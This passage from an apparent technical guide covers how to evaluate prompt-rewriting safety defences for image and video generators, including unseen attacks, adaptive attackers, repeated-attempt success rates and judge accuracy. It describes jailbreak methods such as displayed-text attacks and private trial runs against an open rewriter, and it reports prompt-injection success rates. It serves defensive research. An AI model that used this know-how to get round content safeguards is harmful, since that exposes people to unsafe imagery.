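Rewriting cut the share of flagged prompts by 57.3 percentage points for direct requests but only 10.8 points for displayed text. This comparison overstates the difference because the classifiers examined the whole prompt, including the words to be displayed. If GPT-5.4 copied those words as the user asked, a classifier could still flag the prompt even if the resulting scene was harmless. The difference is 18 points in the image results, which are better evidence because Li and colleagues masked the lettering first.

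The image comparison is also slightly uneven, because the direct requests came from fixed collections, while a program could revise each displayed-text prompt after seeing the result, with up to two attempts per goal. Without this search, 37.9% of the displayed-text prompts produced unsafe images after the defence rewrote them, within the range for the five direct collections (28.8% to 39.0%). The search therefore seems to explain most of the 18-point difference.

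For displayed text, rewriting reduced the rate of unsafe images from 74.2% to 52.5% with the search and from 61.7% to 37.9% without it. It still let through more than a third of attacks in both cases, so it is not adequate on its own. Li and colleagues don't give the rate of unsafe images for direct requests before rewriting, so the reductions for displayed text and direct requests can't be compared.

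The instruction to GPT-5.4 was to preserve the objects, actions, mood and other details of the request. It contained no safety rule, so any removal of unsafe content came from the model's general training. The experiment is therefore closer to the paraphrase control described above than to a test of T2VShield or VALOR. A defence with detailed safety instructions might do better.

Rewriting with a weaker language model, Qwen3-30B, raised the unsafe rate from 74.2% to 80.4% under the same instruction. One likely reason is that the model copied words from the displayed text into the scene description in 77.5% of prompts. Adding an instruction to ignore the meaning of the displayed words reduced the copying to 47.5%, but 72.5% of prompts still produced unsafe images. The generator also receives the displayed words directly, so keeping them out of the scene description doesn't fully solve the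 problem.

Li and colleagues' own mitigation works inside the generator. It masks part of the prompt's embedding during the early denoising steps, when the scene takes shape, and restores it later so that the lettering can form. On FLUX-2-dev, this cut the share of attack prompts whose meaning spread into the scene from 97.5% to 65.0%. The share of words drawn correctly also fell, from 98.5% to 95.0% on one benign test set and from 93.7% to 86.7% on another.

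Li and colleagues tested this partial fix on one generator, and customers of a closed service couldn't install it. An operator with only a rewriter could separate the displayed words from the scene and apply a policy to each. The policy for the words would have to define when the rewriter may change them, since a campaign poster against violence might legitimately name what it opposes.

### What counts as an unseen attack

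Research on image classifiers is an early source of the practice of keeping some attacks out of a defence's design. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) defined an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer doesn't know about and that doesn't change the image's correct label. They proposed six attacks for testing and advised developers not to train on them.

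Kang and colleagues scored each classifier by its accuracy under an attack, relative to the best accuracy they could get by training against that same attack. A common form of training exposes the classifier to images with a small, limited change to every pixel. When they raised that limit from 4 to 32, the score against the trained attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on the six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024) later expanded the approach with eighteen new attacks.

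A rewriter can encounter an attack type in more ways than a classifier can, because much of its design consists of written text. An attack type is unseen in the strict sense only if it played no part in any of the following:

- the instructions to the language model, including the self-check
- the examples, whether fixed or retrieved, and any training data
- the keyword lists
- the prompts that the designer used to set thresholds
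- the choice of design, including the choice of language model and the decision about which version to publish

An attack type can influence the design even if the rewriter never mentions it, which is easy to miss. If a team builds five rewriters, tests them all on triggers and publishes the one that does best, it has used triggers to choose the design. An attack also influences the design if someone reads about it and adds a processing step to deal with it. A dated record of design decisions would help an outsider check for both.

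Designers can also unintentionally affect how a defence handles an attack type. VALOR has a list of words, including "sign", "poster" and "banner", that it treats as evidence of a legitimate warning or notice. Requests for displayed text often contain these words, so VALOR may choose the wrong instruction for a displayed-text attack. The instruction may instead happen to help, and only a test would show which.

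### Freezing the defence and waiting for new attacks

The designer can't remove an attack from a language model's training data. Researchers publish papers, code and sometimes the attack prompts, and a large model may have learned from all of them. If the model recognises a well-known trigger, that result is useful to an operator who faces that trigger, but it is weak evidence that the defence would catch attacks nobody has published.

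The best available remedy is to freeze the whole defence and then test it on attacks published afterwards. This means fixing the exact version of the language model, along with the instructions, examples, lists, thresholds and output checks. A hosted model is harder to freeze because the company may update it without changing its name. Testers who use one should choose a dated version if the company offers it, and otherwise repeat some old tests to see whether the results have changed.

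An attack can be new to both the model and the designer only if it was published after the model's training data ended and after the designer finished the defence. If it was published after the training data ended but before the defence was finished, it won't be in the training data, but the designer may have seen it. Even an attack published after both dates may be a small variation on an old method, so testers should also compare where each attack carries its meaning.

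T2VShield and VALOR both date from 2025, so Li and colleagues' displayed-text attack would be a reasonable later test for versions frozen that year. Li and colleagues haven't publicly released their harmful prompts, but they do provide material for defensive research. Testers would also need a generator that draws text reliably. Only four of the nine open generators Li and colleagues screened did so, and the nine did not include Stable Diffusion 1.4, which VALOR's developers used for much of their testing.

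Waiting for later attacks takes time, and few may appear in a given group. Developers need an earlier answer, even if it comes from a less strict test.

### Leaving out one attack type at a time

Testers can also apply the leave-one-out procedure for content categories to attack types. The gap in attack success rate (ASR) then shows how much the designer gained from knowing about the left-out attack type.

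Testers should leave out whole groups of attacks, not just individual ones. A rewriter designed with MMA-Diffusion in mind may handle QF-Attack well because both rely on optimised strings, so leaving out only QF-Attack would be too easy a test. Testers should also use the same forbidden requests for every attack type. Otherwise, a higher ASR for displayed text might mean only that the displayed-text prompts contained requests the rewriter handles badly. As with categories, testers also need the ASR without a defence for every attack.

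A harder test leaves out an attack type and a content category together. For example, the designer might have no political prompts and no displayed-text prompts in any category. Testers would then try the rewriter on prompts that convey political meaning through displayed text. Success is better evidence of generalisation because the designer had no examples of either the category or the attack type.

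To interpret the result, testers can run the same political displayed-text prompts on four versions of the rewriter:

| Left out of the design | ASR |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Displayed text only | 10% |
| Political content only | 9% |
| Both | 31% |

*Illustrative figures.*

Leaving out displayed text adds 6 percentage points, and leaving out political content adds 5. If the two effects simply added up, leaving out both would give an ASR of 15%. The actual figure is 31%, so there is an extra loss of 16 points:

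extra loss = ASR(both) − ASR(type only) − ASR(category only) + ASR(neither)

In this case, the rewriter could cope when only the subject or only the disguise was new, but it often failed when both were. The two separate tests would not have revealed this. As with the gap for a single category, testers should also report the ASRs behind the figure.

Three content categories and five attack groups make 15 pairs, so testing every pair requires 15 versions of the rewriter, each designed without one category and one attack group. A team with limited resources could start with the pairs that seem most likely to occur in its product.

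### Using JailbreakDiffBench

*JailbreakDiffBench* provides much of the material for these tests. It has 10,000 benign prompts, 3,750 harmful ones in nine categories and 2,000 attack prompts from MMA. To compare five attacks, Jin and colleagues used 50 harmful prompts from each of eight categories, leaving out copyright. Testers could therefore divide the results by both category and attack, although the published table combines the categories. With only 50 prompts for each pairing of category and attack, each success changes the ASR by two percentage points, so small differences between pairings would not be reliable.

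The labels in *JailbreakDiffBench* are fairly careful. According to its supplement, five people labelled each item independently, at least three had to agree on the label, and the annotators discussed items where no label had a majority. When Jin and colleagues relabelled I2P in this way, they classified 36.3% of its prompts as safe or irrelevant to image safety, and another 35.1% as copyright problems. I2P therefore contains many prompts that don't ask for the harm its original labels suggest. This affects many published results for rewriters and other defences, because prompts that were never going to produce unsafe images lower the ASR with and without a defence.

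An operator would have to adapt the political category because it combines disinformation with any reference to political figures or famous people, and many operators permit some of those pictures. Jin and colleagues also built the benchmark around checkers that either allow or block a prompt, so testers would have to insert a rewriter before the generator, save each rewritten prompt, and judge the resulting image against the original policy.

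The five attacks cover only unusual strings, replaced words and fluent language. Testers would need other sources for attacks that use displayed text, accompanying images or conversations. Jin and colleagues leave video generators and models that take both text and images to future work, although they designed the framework to support video. They also run a leaderboard that accepts new attack sets. If other researchers contribute, it could supply later attacks for testing a frozen defence.

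## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence

Testers need an adaptive attack to measure how well a rewriter resists someone who looks at each result and revises the prompt. A fixed list of prompts from an attack published after the designer froze the rewriter would be new to it, but those prompts wouldn't change in response to what the rewriter does.

### Why fixed attack sets can overstate robustness

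Researchers often build an attack set by trying many prompts on an undefended generator and keeping the ones that produce unsafe output. This process doesn't select for prompts that would still work after a rewriter changed them.

Suppose 400 prompts produce unsafe images on the undefended generator, and 20 of them still do so after rewriting. The attack success rate on this fixed set is 5%. An attacker who runs the same prompts through the defended generator learns which 20 still work, and can then use only those and variations on them. This attacker will succeed far more than 5% of the time, even though the rewriter has not changed.

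Tests of language models show that attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, covers attacks that hide malicious instructions in the emails or files an AI agent reads. Against an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack that red-teamers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The red-teamers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the higher success rate wasn't merely the result of tuning the attacks to the test tasks.

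Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

None of these systems rewrites prompts for an image generator, so the size of the effect may differ for one that does. But Li and colleagues' displayed-text experiment used a language-model rewriter, and even a search of at most two attempts per goal clearly helped the attacker.

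### What an adaptive test has to state

A report that a defence "resisted adaptive attacks" is hard to interpret without at least five details:

| Detail | What the report should say |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker has the rewriter's instructions, examples and language model, and the generator's internals |
| Feedback | Whether the attacker sees the image, the rewritten prompt, refusals or any scores |
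| Attempts | How many the attacker gets for each forbidden request, and what counts as one |
| Testers | Whether the designers or outsiders ran the attack |
| Success by attempts | The ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, for example, and not only at the end |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have access to the model's internals, those who see its outputs with their scores, and those who see only the final output. A rewriter needs a finer division because it produces an extra output, the rewritten prompt. If the service shows this prompt, an attacker can immediately see which parts of the request survived. Otherwise the attacker has to infer this from the image, which is slower and less reliable because a harmless image could mean that the rewriter removed the unsafe meaning or that the generator ignored it.

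An attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects how many attempts they can make. T2VShield's usual language model is open, and its prompt template is public. An attacker could therefore run much of the rewriter on a private computer and submit only the prompts that get past it. The operator would see a handful of requests, even if the attacker had tried thousands of prompts. Testers should count these private attempts separately from the ones the service receives.

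The definition of an attempt can vary too. It could mean resending the same prompt, sending a revised one, or receiving one of several images from a single prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that a common form of ASR counts a goal as achieved if any response succeeds, so it measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of responses that succeed. Two attacks with the same number of responses can also need very different amounts of computing, for example if one uses a second model to write its prompts.

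Designers know a defence's weak points best, but they have little incentive to keep looking for attacks once their first ideas fail. A good arrangement is to give an outside team full access to the defence and reward the team for attacks that succeed.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

A low ASR can mean that the defence is good or that the attack is bad. Several checks help to separate the two:

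- Measure success without the defence, as with fixed attack sets, and allow the same number of attempts.
- Run the final, adapted prompts on the undefended generator as well. An attack may get past a defence only by turning its prompts into harmless ones.
- Compare the result with fixed attack sets. An adaptive attacker can always submit prompts from a published list, so an adaptive attack that does worse than the list is a poor one.
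- Try the attack on a defence known to be weak, such as a short keyword list. An attack that can't beat this is unlikely to find subtler weaknesses.
- Check whether success is still rising when the test ends. If it is, the final figure understates what a more patient attacker could do.

### Success over repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt produces unsafe output. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case, so:

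success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.15 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. A defence that stops 85% of single attempts would therefore fail against most attackers who try ten times. Even with p = 0.01, an attacker who tries 90 times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates success when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all requests succeed 30% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is still 15%, but after ten attempts the attacker has succeeded on 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 49% of requests, and more attempts can't raise this above 50%. If an operator knows only that 15% of the prompts on a list succeeded when each was tried once, it can't tell whether the figure after ten attempts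 will be close to 15%, 49% or 80%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by letting p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Testers make a few attempts at each request, fit the curve to the results and use it to estimate success over many attempts. Under this model:

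success within k attempts = 1 − [β ÷ (α + β)] × [(β + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1) ÷ (α + β + k − 1)]

Each bracket is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The brackets get closer to 1 because a request that has already failed several times is probably hard. With α = 0.3 and β = 1.7, the average p is again 0.15, but the chance of success within ten attempts is about 47%. This method could save a lot of computing for video generators, though it covers only an attacker who keeps sampling the same way.

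The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n underestimates the chance of at least one success in n attempts when the attacker learns from earlier ones. Suppose the first attempt has a 2% chance of success and each revision adds 2 percentage points, so that the tenth has a 20% chance. The attacker then has about a 69% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, whereas the formula with p = 0.02 gives only 18%.

The rewriter's randomness setting also affects what an attacker gains by resubmitting a prompt. If the rewriter always returns the same output for the same prompt, resubmitting changes only the generator's random noise. If its output varies, each resubmission is another chance to get a rewrite that fails to stop the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a related result for language models tested on 100 harmful prompts. Increasing the randomness of the answers barely changed the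 average one-attempt ASR, except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed how success rates were spread across prompts. Two configurations with the same one-attempt ASR can therefore have different ASRs over many attempts. The paper also warns against comparing one attack's best result from 392 tries with another's result from a single try.

Published tests of hidden-instruction attacks on Claude models show that the formula can be far off. The figures in the table come from CAISI, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

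| Model | Source | One attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier on Security | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
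| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

*The tests differ, so the rows don't rank the models.*

The formula's estimates were too high every time, most likely because some requests were much harder than others. But measured success still rose greatly with more attempts, about tenfold for Opus 5. Testers should therefore measure ASR across the full range of attempts where they can, and use the formula only to show roughly why a low one-attempt ASR may not be enough.

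Repeated attempts also give the safety judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, and its errors are independent, an attack that generates 100 harmless images for a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for a similar reason, and testers of rewriters should do the same.

### SafeGuider's adaptive test

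Qi and colleagues attacked their own defence, SafeGuider, which classifies a prompt by its end marker's embedding and deletes words from prompts it flags. Their attacker knew everything about both the generator and the defence. They started from P4D, a set of nudity prompts, and measured success as:

adaptive ASR = share of prompts that pass the classifier × share of those that produce unsafe images

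The original prompts were strong, with an attack success rate of 87.22% against the undefended generator. With SafeGuider, the rate was 0.46% before the attacker adapted, and adding extra end markers to the prompts didn't change it.

A second attack optimised the prompts for two goals, producing nudity and passing the classifier, and used a weight to balance them. When passing the classifier was the only goal, 7.34% of prompts got through, but only 13.33% of those produced nudity, for a combined rate of 0.98%. The combined rate was highest, at 1.84%, when the goals were weighted equally. Qi and colleagues explain that the goals conflict because removing the signs of nudity from the embedding also removes much of what makes the generator draw it.

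SafeGuider did well on this measure, though the numbers are small. Qi and colleagues' percentages for P4D imply a set of 218 prompts, so adaptation raised the number of successes from one to four. (Confidence intervals, which show how uncertain such small counts are, belong with the scoring of any test.)

The more serious problem is that the measure omits every prompt that SafeGuider flagged and edited but failed to make safe. In the earlier formula, u = (1 − d)a + dr, it includes (1 − d)a but not dr. Since SafeGuider flags nearly all these prompts, dr could easily be the larger term. In Qi and colleagues' separate test on the original P4D prompts, the complete system removed 82.57% of the nudity a detector had found, leaving about a sixth. An attacker who wanted images might therefore let the classifier flag the prompt and try to keep the unsafe meaning through the deletions. The adaptive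 test didn't measure how often this would succeed.

### AEGIS's white-box test

*AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that works inside the generator. It finds the small share of attention heads (components that help carry meaning into the picture) that respond most to nudity or violence, and pushes their activity away from a stored unsafe example during generation.

In the adaptive test, published in July 2026, the attacker knew which heads AEGIS watches. Huang and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of a few tokens at the end of each prompt, again with two goals: to reduce the activity that AEGIS looks for and to stay close to the original prompt's embedding. They measured ASR as the share of finished images that a classifier flagged as unsafe. This is a better measure than SafeGuider's because it includes every failure the user would see.

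They describe the result as "near zero across all settings", but show it only in a chart and don't break it down by number of attempts. The attack reduced the activity that AEGIS monitors, but it also moved the prompts far from their originals. The altered prompts may have lost their unsafe meaning, in which case they would have failed on the undefended generator too.

The adaptive attack may also have been weak. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AEGIS, 9% of images from a fixed set of Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts were still unsafe. If the adaptive test covered nudity on the same generator, the fixed set was more effective than the adaptive attack. On FLUX.1, a newer generator, the fixed set succeeded 47.76% of the time, so an attacker wouldn't need to adapt. The nudity classifier also counts bare feet and armpits, which inflates these figures somewhat.

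Huang and colleagues also tested SafeGuider on fixed prompt sets, judging the finished images. Attacks got through 22% of the time with Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts and 37% of the time with PGJ, which uses fluent, indirect language. Both rates are far above the 1.84% from SafeGuider's own adaptive test. The prompts and the judge were different, but most of the gap probably comes from counting all the images and trying another attack type. A realistic attacker can also change attack type, so an adaptive test should cover several types and report the most successful one.

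The designers ran both adaptive tests themselves, and neither defence uses a language model to rewrite prompts. The conflict that protected SafeGuider may be weaker for a rewriter such as T2VShield, because SafeGuider's classifier uses the same embedding that steers the generator and a language model doesn't. But the unsafe meaning also has to survive in the rewritten text, which is an obstacle for triggers. The SafeGuider and AEGIS results can't show which effect is larger.

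### How realistic the attacker should be

Some developers may object that these tests assume an unrealistically powerful attacker. The public can't see a commercial generator's internals and has to pay for images, and the operator can suspend users' accounts. These developers may therefore consider a defence good enough for most services if it fails only after thousands of attempts by an expert.

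Nasr and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. They also assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, as is usual in computer security. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary rented hardware isn't secure, even if few users would bother to break it.

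The objection is strongest for attacks that need a system's internals, such as those Jing and colleagues ran on PromptSafe, but much weaker for limits on attempts. T2VShield takes about 17 seconds per prompt, so someone with a private copy on similar hardware could make about 5,000 attempts a day without the operator seeing any of them.

Attackers also share what they find, so a prompt that takes one person 1,000 attempts to discover may work on the first try for everyone who copies it. In CAISI's agent tests, attacks developed in one simulated workplace also worked in three others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts, roughly 600 each, and found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. Some attacks worked across several models, and those that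 worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. A limit of ten attempts per account would slow each person down but wouldn't stop a successful prompt from spreading.

How much this matters depends on the harm. An operator may tolerate an occasional nude image that only a persistent user can obtain and only that user sees. But one convincing picture of a real politician in an invented scandal can cause harm once someone posts it, so success within many attempts is the more relevant figure for political content.

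Operators can include realistic limits in the test instead of using them to dismiss it. If a service suspends accounts after five flagged prompts, testers should attack it with that rule on, allowing a stated number of new accounts, and then repeat the attack with the rule off. VentureBeat similarly reported separate figures for Opus 4.6. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. The test with limits is a better guide to what an operator will see in the near term, but a developer who claims that the rewriter itself is robust needs a good result without them.

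## Scoring safety, preserved meaning and uncertainty

Any attack success rate (ASR) depends on the safety judge, whether the attacks come from a fixed list or an adaptive attacker. If the judge can't recognise a kind of harm, every output that shows it is counted as a success for the rewriter. Most published rates come from automatic judges, which make more mistakes in some content categories than in others.

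### How accurate judges are in each category

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight image judges on about 10,000 images that they had labelled themselves. Half came from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They scored each judge with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the judge flags):

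F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1. The table gives the results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Sexual | Violent | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.550 | 0.266 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.426 | 0.600 |
| Q16 | Not covered | 0.648 | 0.482 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.785 | Not covered | Not covered |
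| NudeNet | 0.624 | Not covered | Not covered |

NudeNet detects nudity, so it can't score violence or politics. A tester who used it on violent prompts would find almost every image "safe", with or without a defence. The general-purpose models cover every category, but they need a written policy. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when they included definitions of unsafe content.

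*T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports even larger gaps. The next table shows the share of risky images that each judge recognised, but not the false-alarm rates.

| Judge | Explicit | Weapons and conflicts | Bloody | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 10.5% | 79.2% | 88.5% | 32.8% |
| NSFW detector | 97.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B with category definitions | 97.4% | 77.2% | 91.9% | 96.7% |
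| Qwen-2.5-VL-3B with specific details to look for | 95.2% | 96.2% | 91.6% | 96.1% |

In the last row, the team told the model which risky details people had found in earlier images from the same prompt. This helped a lot with weapons, but in a test of a rewriter, the judge may look only for the listed details and pass an image in which the rewriter has removed them but the generator has drawn a different unsafe one.

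Newer models are better, but they are still weak at detecting harm that comes from a combination of elements, as it often does in political pictures. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests judges on sets of images that look harmless separately but are harmful together. GPT-5.4 caught 75.6% of the unsafe sets, while four commercial moderation services caught between 10.5% and 30.0%. The paper's own model did better on violent conflict than on sexual content, the reverse of the usual pattern in *UnsafeBench*, so testers can't assume sexual content is always the easiest to judge.

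An image's style also affects how accurately judges score its safety. Qu and colleagues turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings and found that three judges trained only on real photographs recognised fewer of them as unsafe when the painted style was stronger. VALOR's instructions recommend artistic language, so a rewriter could turn a request for an explicit photograph into one for an equally explicit painting. The measured ASR would then fall even though the content had barely changed.

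### How judge errors change the attack success rate

Let t be the true unsafe rate, h the share of unsafe images that the judge catches, and f the share of safe images that it wrongly flags. Then:

reported rate = t × h + (1 − t) × f

Jin and colleagues measured h and f for several judges on over 11,000 AI-generated images with human labels. The last three columns below apply the formula to their figures.

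| Judge | h | f | Reported if t = 0% | Reported if t = 5% | Reported if t = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 28.0% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 19.0% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

A tester using the last judge would report an ASR of 1.4% for a system that produced unsafe images 30% of the time. GPT-4o is much better, but a tester using it would still report 2.9% for a system that never produced any. A difference between 2% and 3% therefore means little unless people have checked the images.

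Testers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

t = (reported rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

The correction works only if h and f are measured on images similar to those being scored. A rewriter tends to remove blatant content and leave borderline cases, which are harder to judge, so h may be lower on its outputs than on a standard test set. Both values also need to be measured separately for each category. Suppose a judge catches 95% of unsafe sexual images and 50% of unsafe political ones, with no false alarms. If 20% of the images in each category are unsafe, the reported rates will be 19% and 10%, and the defence will look almost twice as good on political content.

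False alarms are more common for video because a single flagged frame can make the whole clip count as unsafe. If a judge wrongly flags 2.9% of frames and its errors are independent across frames, it will flag about 44% of harmless 20-frame clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real rate is probably lower, but testers should measure it on whole clips.

Using several judges helps somewhat. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, scored 10,000 images from each of their models with four independent classifiers, so their results didn't depend on one classifier's mistakes. But judges can miss the same images. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V had passed as safe. Counting an image as unsafe if any judge flags it catches more harmful images but also raises more false alarms. The common pairing of Q16 and NudeNet had an F1 of only 0.665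 across the categories it covers.

### When people need to label the images

Labelling everything by hand is slow and exposes people to unpleasant material, so a sensible plan is to use an automatic judge for most images and people where it is least reliable. Human labels are most important when:

- nobody has measured the judge's accuracy in the category, as is often true of political content
- the reported rate is low enough for false alarms to make up much of it
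- two judges disagree
- the image is close to the policy's boundary

*RISE* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, uses Gemini as its judge and follows a similar rule. For the content categories added to its main tests, people labelled a sample of images for each generator and category, and the researchers multiplied the rate at which Gemini flagged images by its precision on that sample. When the rate was in single digits, they reviewed the images by hand instead, because most of the flagged images could have been false alarms.

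Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the unsafe images that the judge missed. To estimate those, people also have to label some images that the judge passed. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 1,000 images and people confirm that 30 of them are unsafe. People then check a random 200 of the other 960 and find 4 unsafe, which implies about 19 in all. The estimated unsafe rate is (30 + 19) ÷ 1,000, or 4.9%, compared with 4.0% from the judge alone and 3.0% after correcting only for precision.

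Labelled boundary cases are also the best way to choose a judge model. Dhoot and colleagues compared five candidates for GuardPaint on hand-checked pictures of swimwear, contact sports and classical nudes, because all five handled obvious violations easily. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and on ambiguous images their reasoning sometimes contradicted the final label.

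A judge's published accuracy may have been measured on easier images than these. One of the two test sets in *SafeVision* includes only images whose category four models agreed on, which would have removed many hard cases. People labelled the other set. SafeVision led GPT-4o by 8.6% on the first set and 15.5% on the second, though the sets' categories also differed.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The labels in *UnsafeBench* had only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.47. DiSCO's reference images reached 0.741, but only after Zhang and colleagues had set aside the images that any annotator found uncertain. Testers should give annotators the written policy, hide which system made each image and publish the level of agreement.

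### When one detector both triggers and scores a defence

DiSCO's main tests used NudeNet both to select prompts for treatment and to score the final images. If NudeNet missed nudity in the first image, DiSCO left the prompt unchanged, and the prompt counted as safe in both the before and after results.

Suppose, for example, that 100 attack prompts produce 80 unsafe images, of which NudeNet detects 60. DiSCO treats those 60 prompts, and 40 of them still produce unsafe images, of which NudeNet detects 30.

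| | Unsafe according to NudeNet | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Before DiSCO | 60 | 80 |
| After DiSCO | 30 | 60 (40 treated and 20 never treated) |

The reported rate halves, while the true rate falls by only a quarter. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many images NudeNet missed, so the size of the error in their results is unknown.

People labelled the reference images that guide DiSCO's search, so the search doesn't directly optimise for passing NudeNet. This removes one source of bias, but NudeNet still determines which prompts DiSCO is applied to.

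A second judge must be able to detect the relevant harm. Zhang and colleagues also used Q16 to score their test of APT, an attack that aims to produce nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 without DiSCO, the attack raised the unsafe rate measured by NudeNet but lowered the rate measured by Q16 from 22.0% to 13.4%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Q16 rate fell because APT concentrates on nudity and so produces fewer of the broader harms that Q16 detects. A better check for DiSCO would be to have people, or a different judge that covers nudity, score a sample of all the final images, including the untreated ones. Any defence that includes an image check needs the same precaution if testers would otherwise use that check to score it.

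### Why a low unsafe rate is not enough

A rewriter that replaced every prompt with a request for a bowl of fruit would have an ASR of 0%. It would also be useless. Testers therefore need to report three measures together:

| Measure | Prompts to use | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | Attack prompts | Unsafe outputs ÷ all attack prompts |
| Preserved meaning | Attack prompts with some permitted content | Permitted details shown ÷ permitted details requested |
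| Benign damage | Permitted prompts | Prompts the rewriter spoils ÷ prompts the generator handles correctly without it |

The Tianjin team's results for political figures show how much the ranking of defences can depend on the measure. MACE, a defence that retrains the generator, reduced the share of unsafe prompts to 0.5%, compared with 20.1% for SPEED. But MACE's score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 30.97 to 25.66, while SPEED's was 31.01.

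Testers can measure preserved meaning by listing the permitted details in each attack prompt before the test. People or a vision-language model can then check which of those details appear in the image. If a prompt asks for a battlefield at dawn with graphic wounds, the list would contain the battlefield and the dawn, and an image of a battlefield at noon would score 1 out of 2. Some adversarial triggers contain no readable request, so testers should exclude those prompts from this measure and report how many they excluded.

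### What CLIP similarity measures

Most researchers use CLIP similarity because it takes little compute. The score is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and a text, often multiplied by 100. When Zhang and colleagues applied DiSCO to 100 ordinary captions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average score fell from 26.5 to 25.1.

The drop is about 5% of the original score, but this understates the loss because even an unrelated picture would score above zero. Testers can find the realistic minimum by scoring images against captions from other images. If these mismatched pairs averaged 15 (an invented figure), the score would have dropped from 11.5 points above the minimum to 10.1, a loss of about 12%.

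CLIP similarity is also misleading on attack prompts. The original prompt asks for something forbidden, so the image from a perfect rewrite should match it less well than the image from a failed one. Comparing the image with only the permitted part of the prompt avoids this problem.

Some researchers compare the original and rewritten prompts instead of assessing the image. The similarity between original prompts and DiSCO's versions averaged between 0.84 and 0.92, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the meaning survived. However, DiSCO keeps the whole original prompt and adds words to the end, so high similarity is expected. In one of their examples, the added words include "no people, copy space", which could remove the subject from the picture. The average similarity for that combination of attack and defence was still 0.89.

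Similarity scores can rank sets of images in the wrong order, as results from Jin and colleagues suggest. Jin and colleagues scored images with BLIP, another model that compares images with text, and separately used GPT-4o to check whether each image matched the original request. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images from the SneakyPrompt attack had a higher average BLIP score than those from MMA (5.09 against 4.88), but GPT-4o classed only 30.1% of them as matches, against 58.4% for MMA. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but a gap this large is a good reason to check a sample by hand.

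### Permitted prompts close to the boundary
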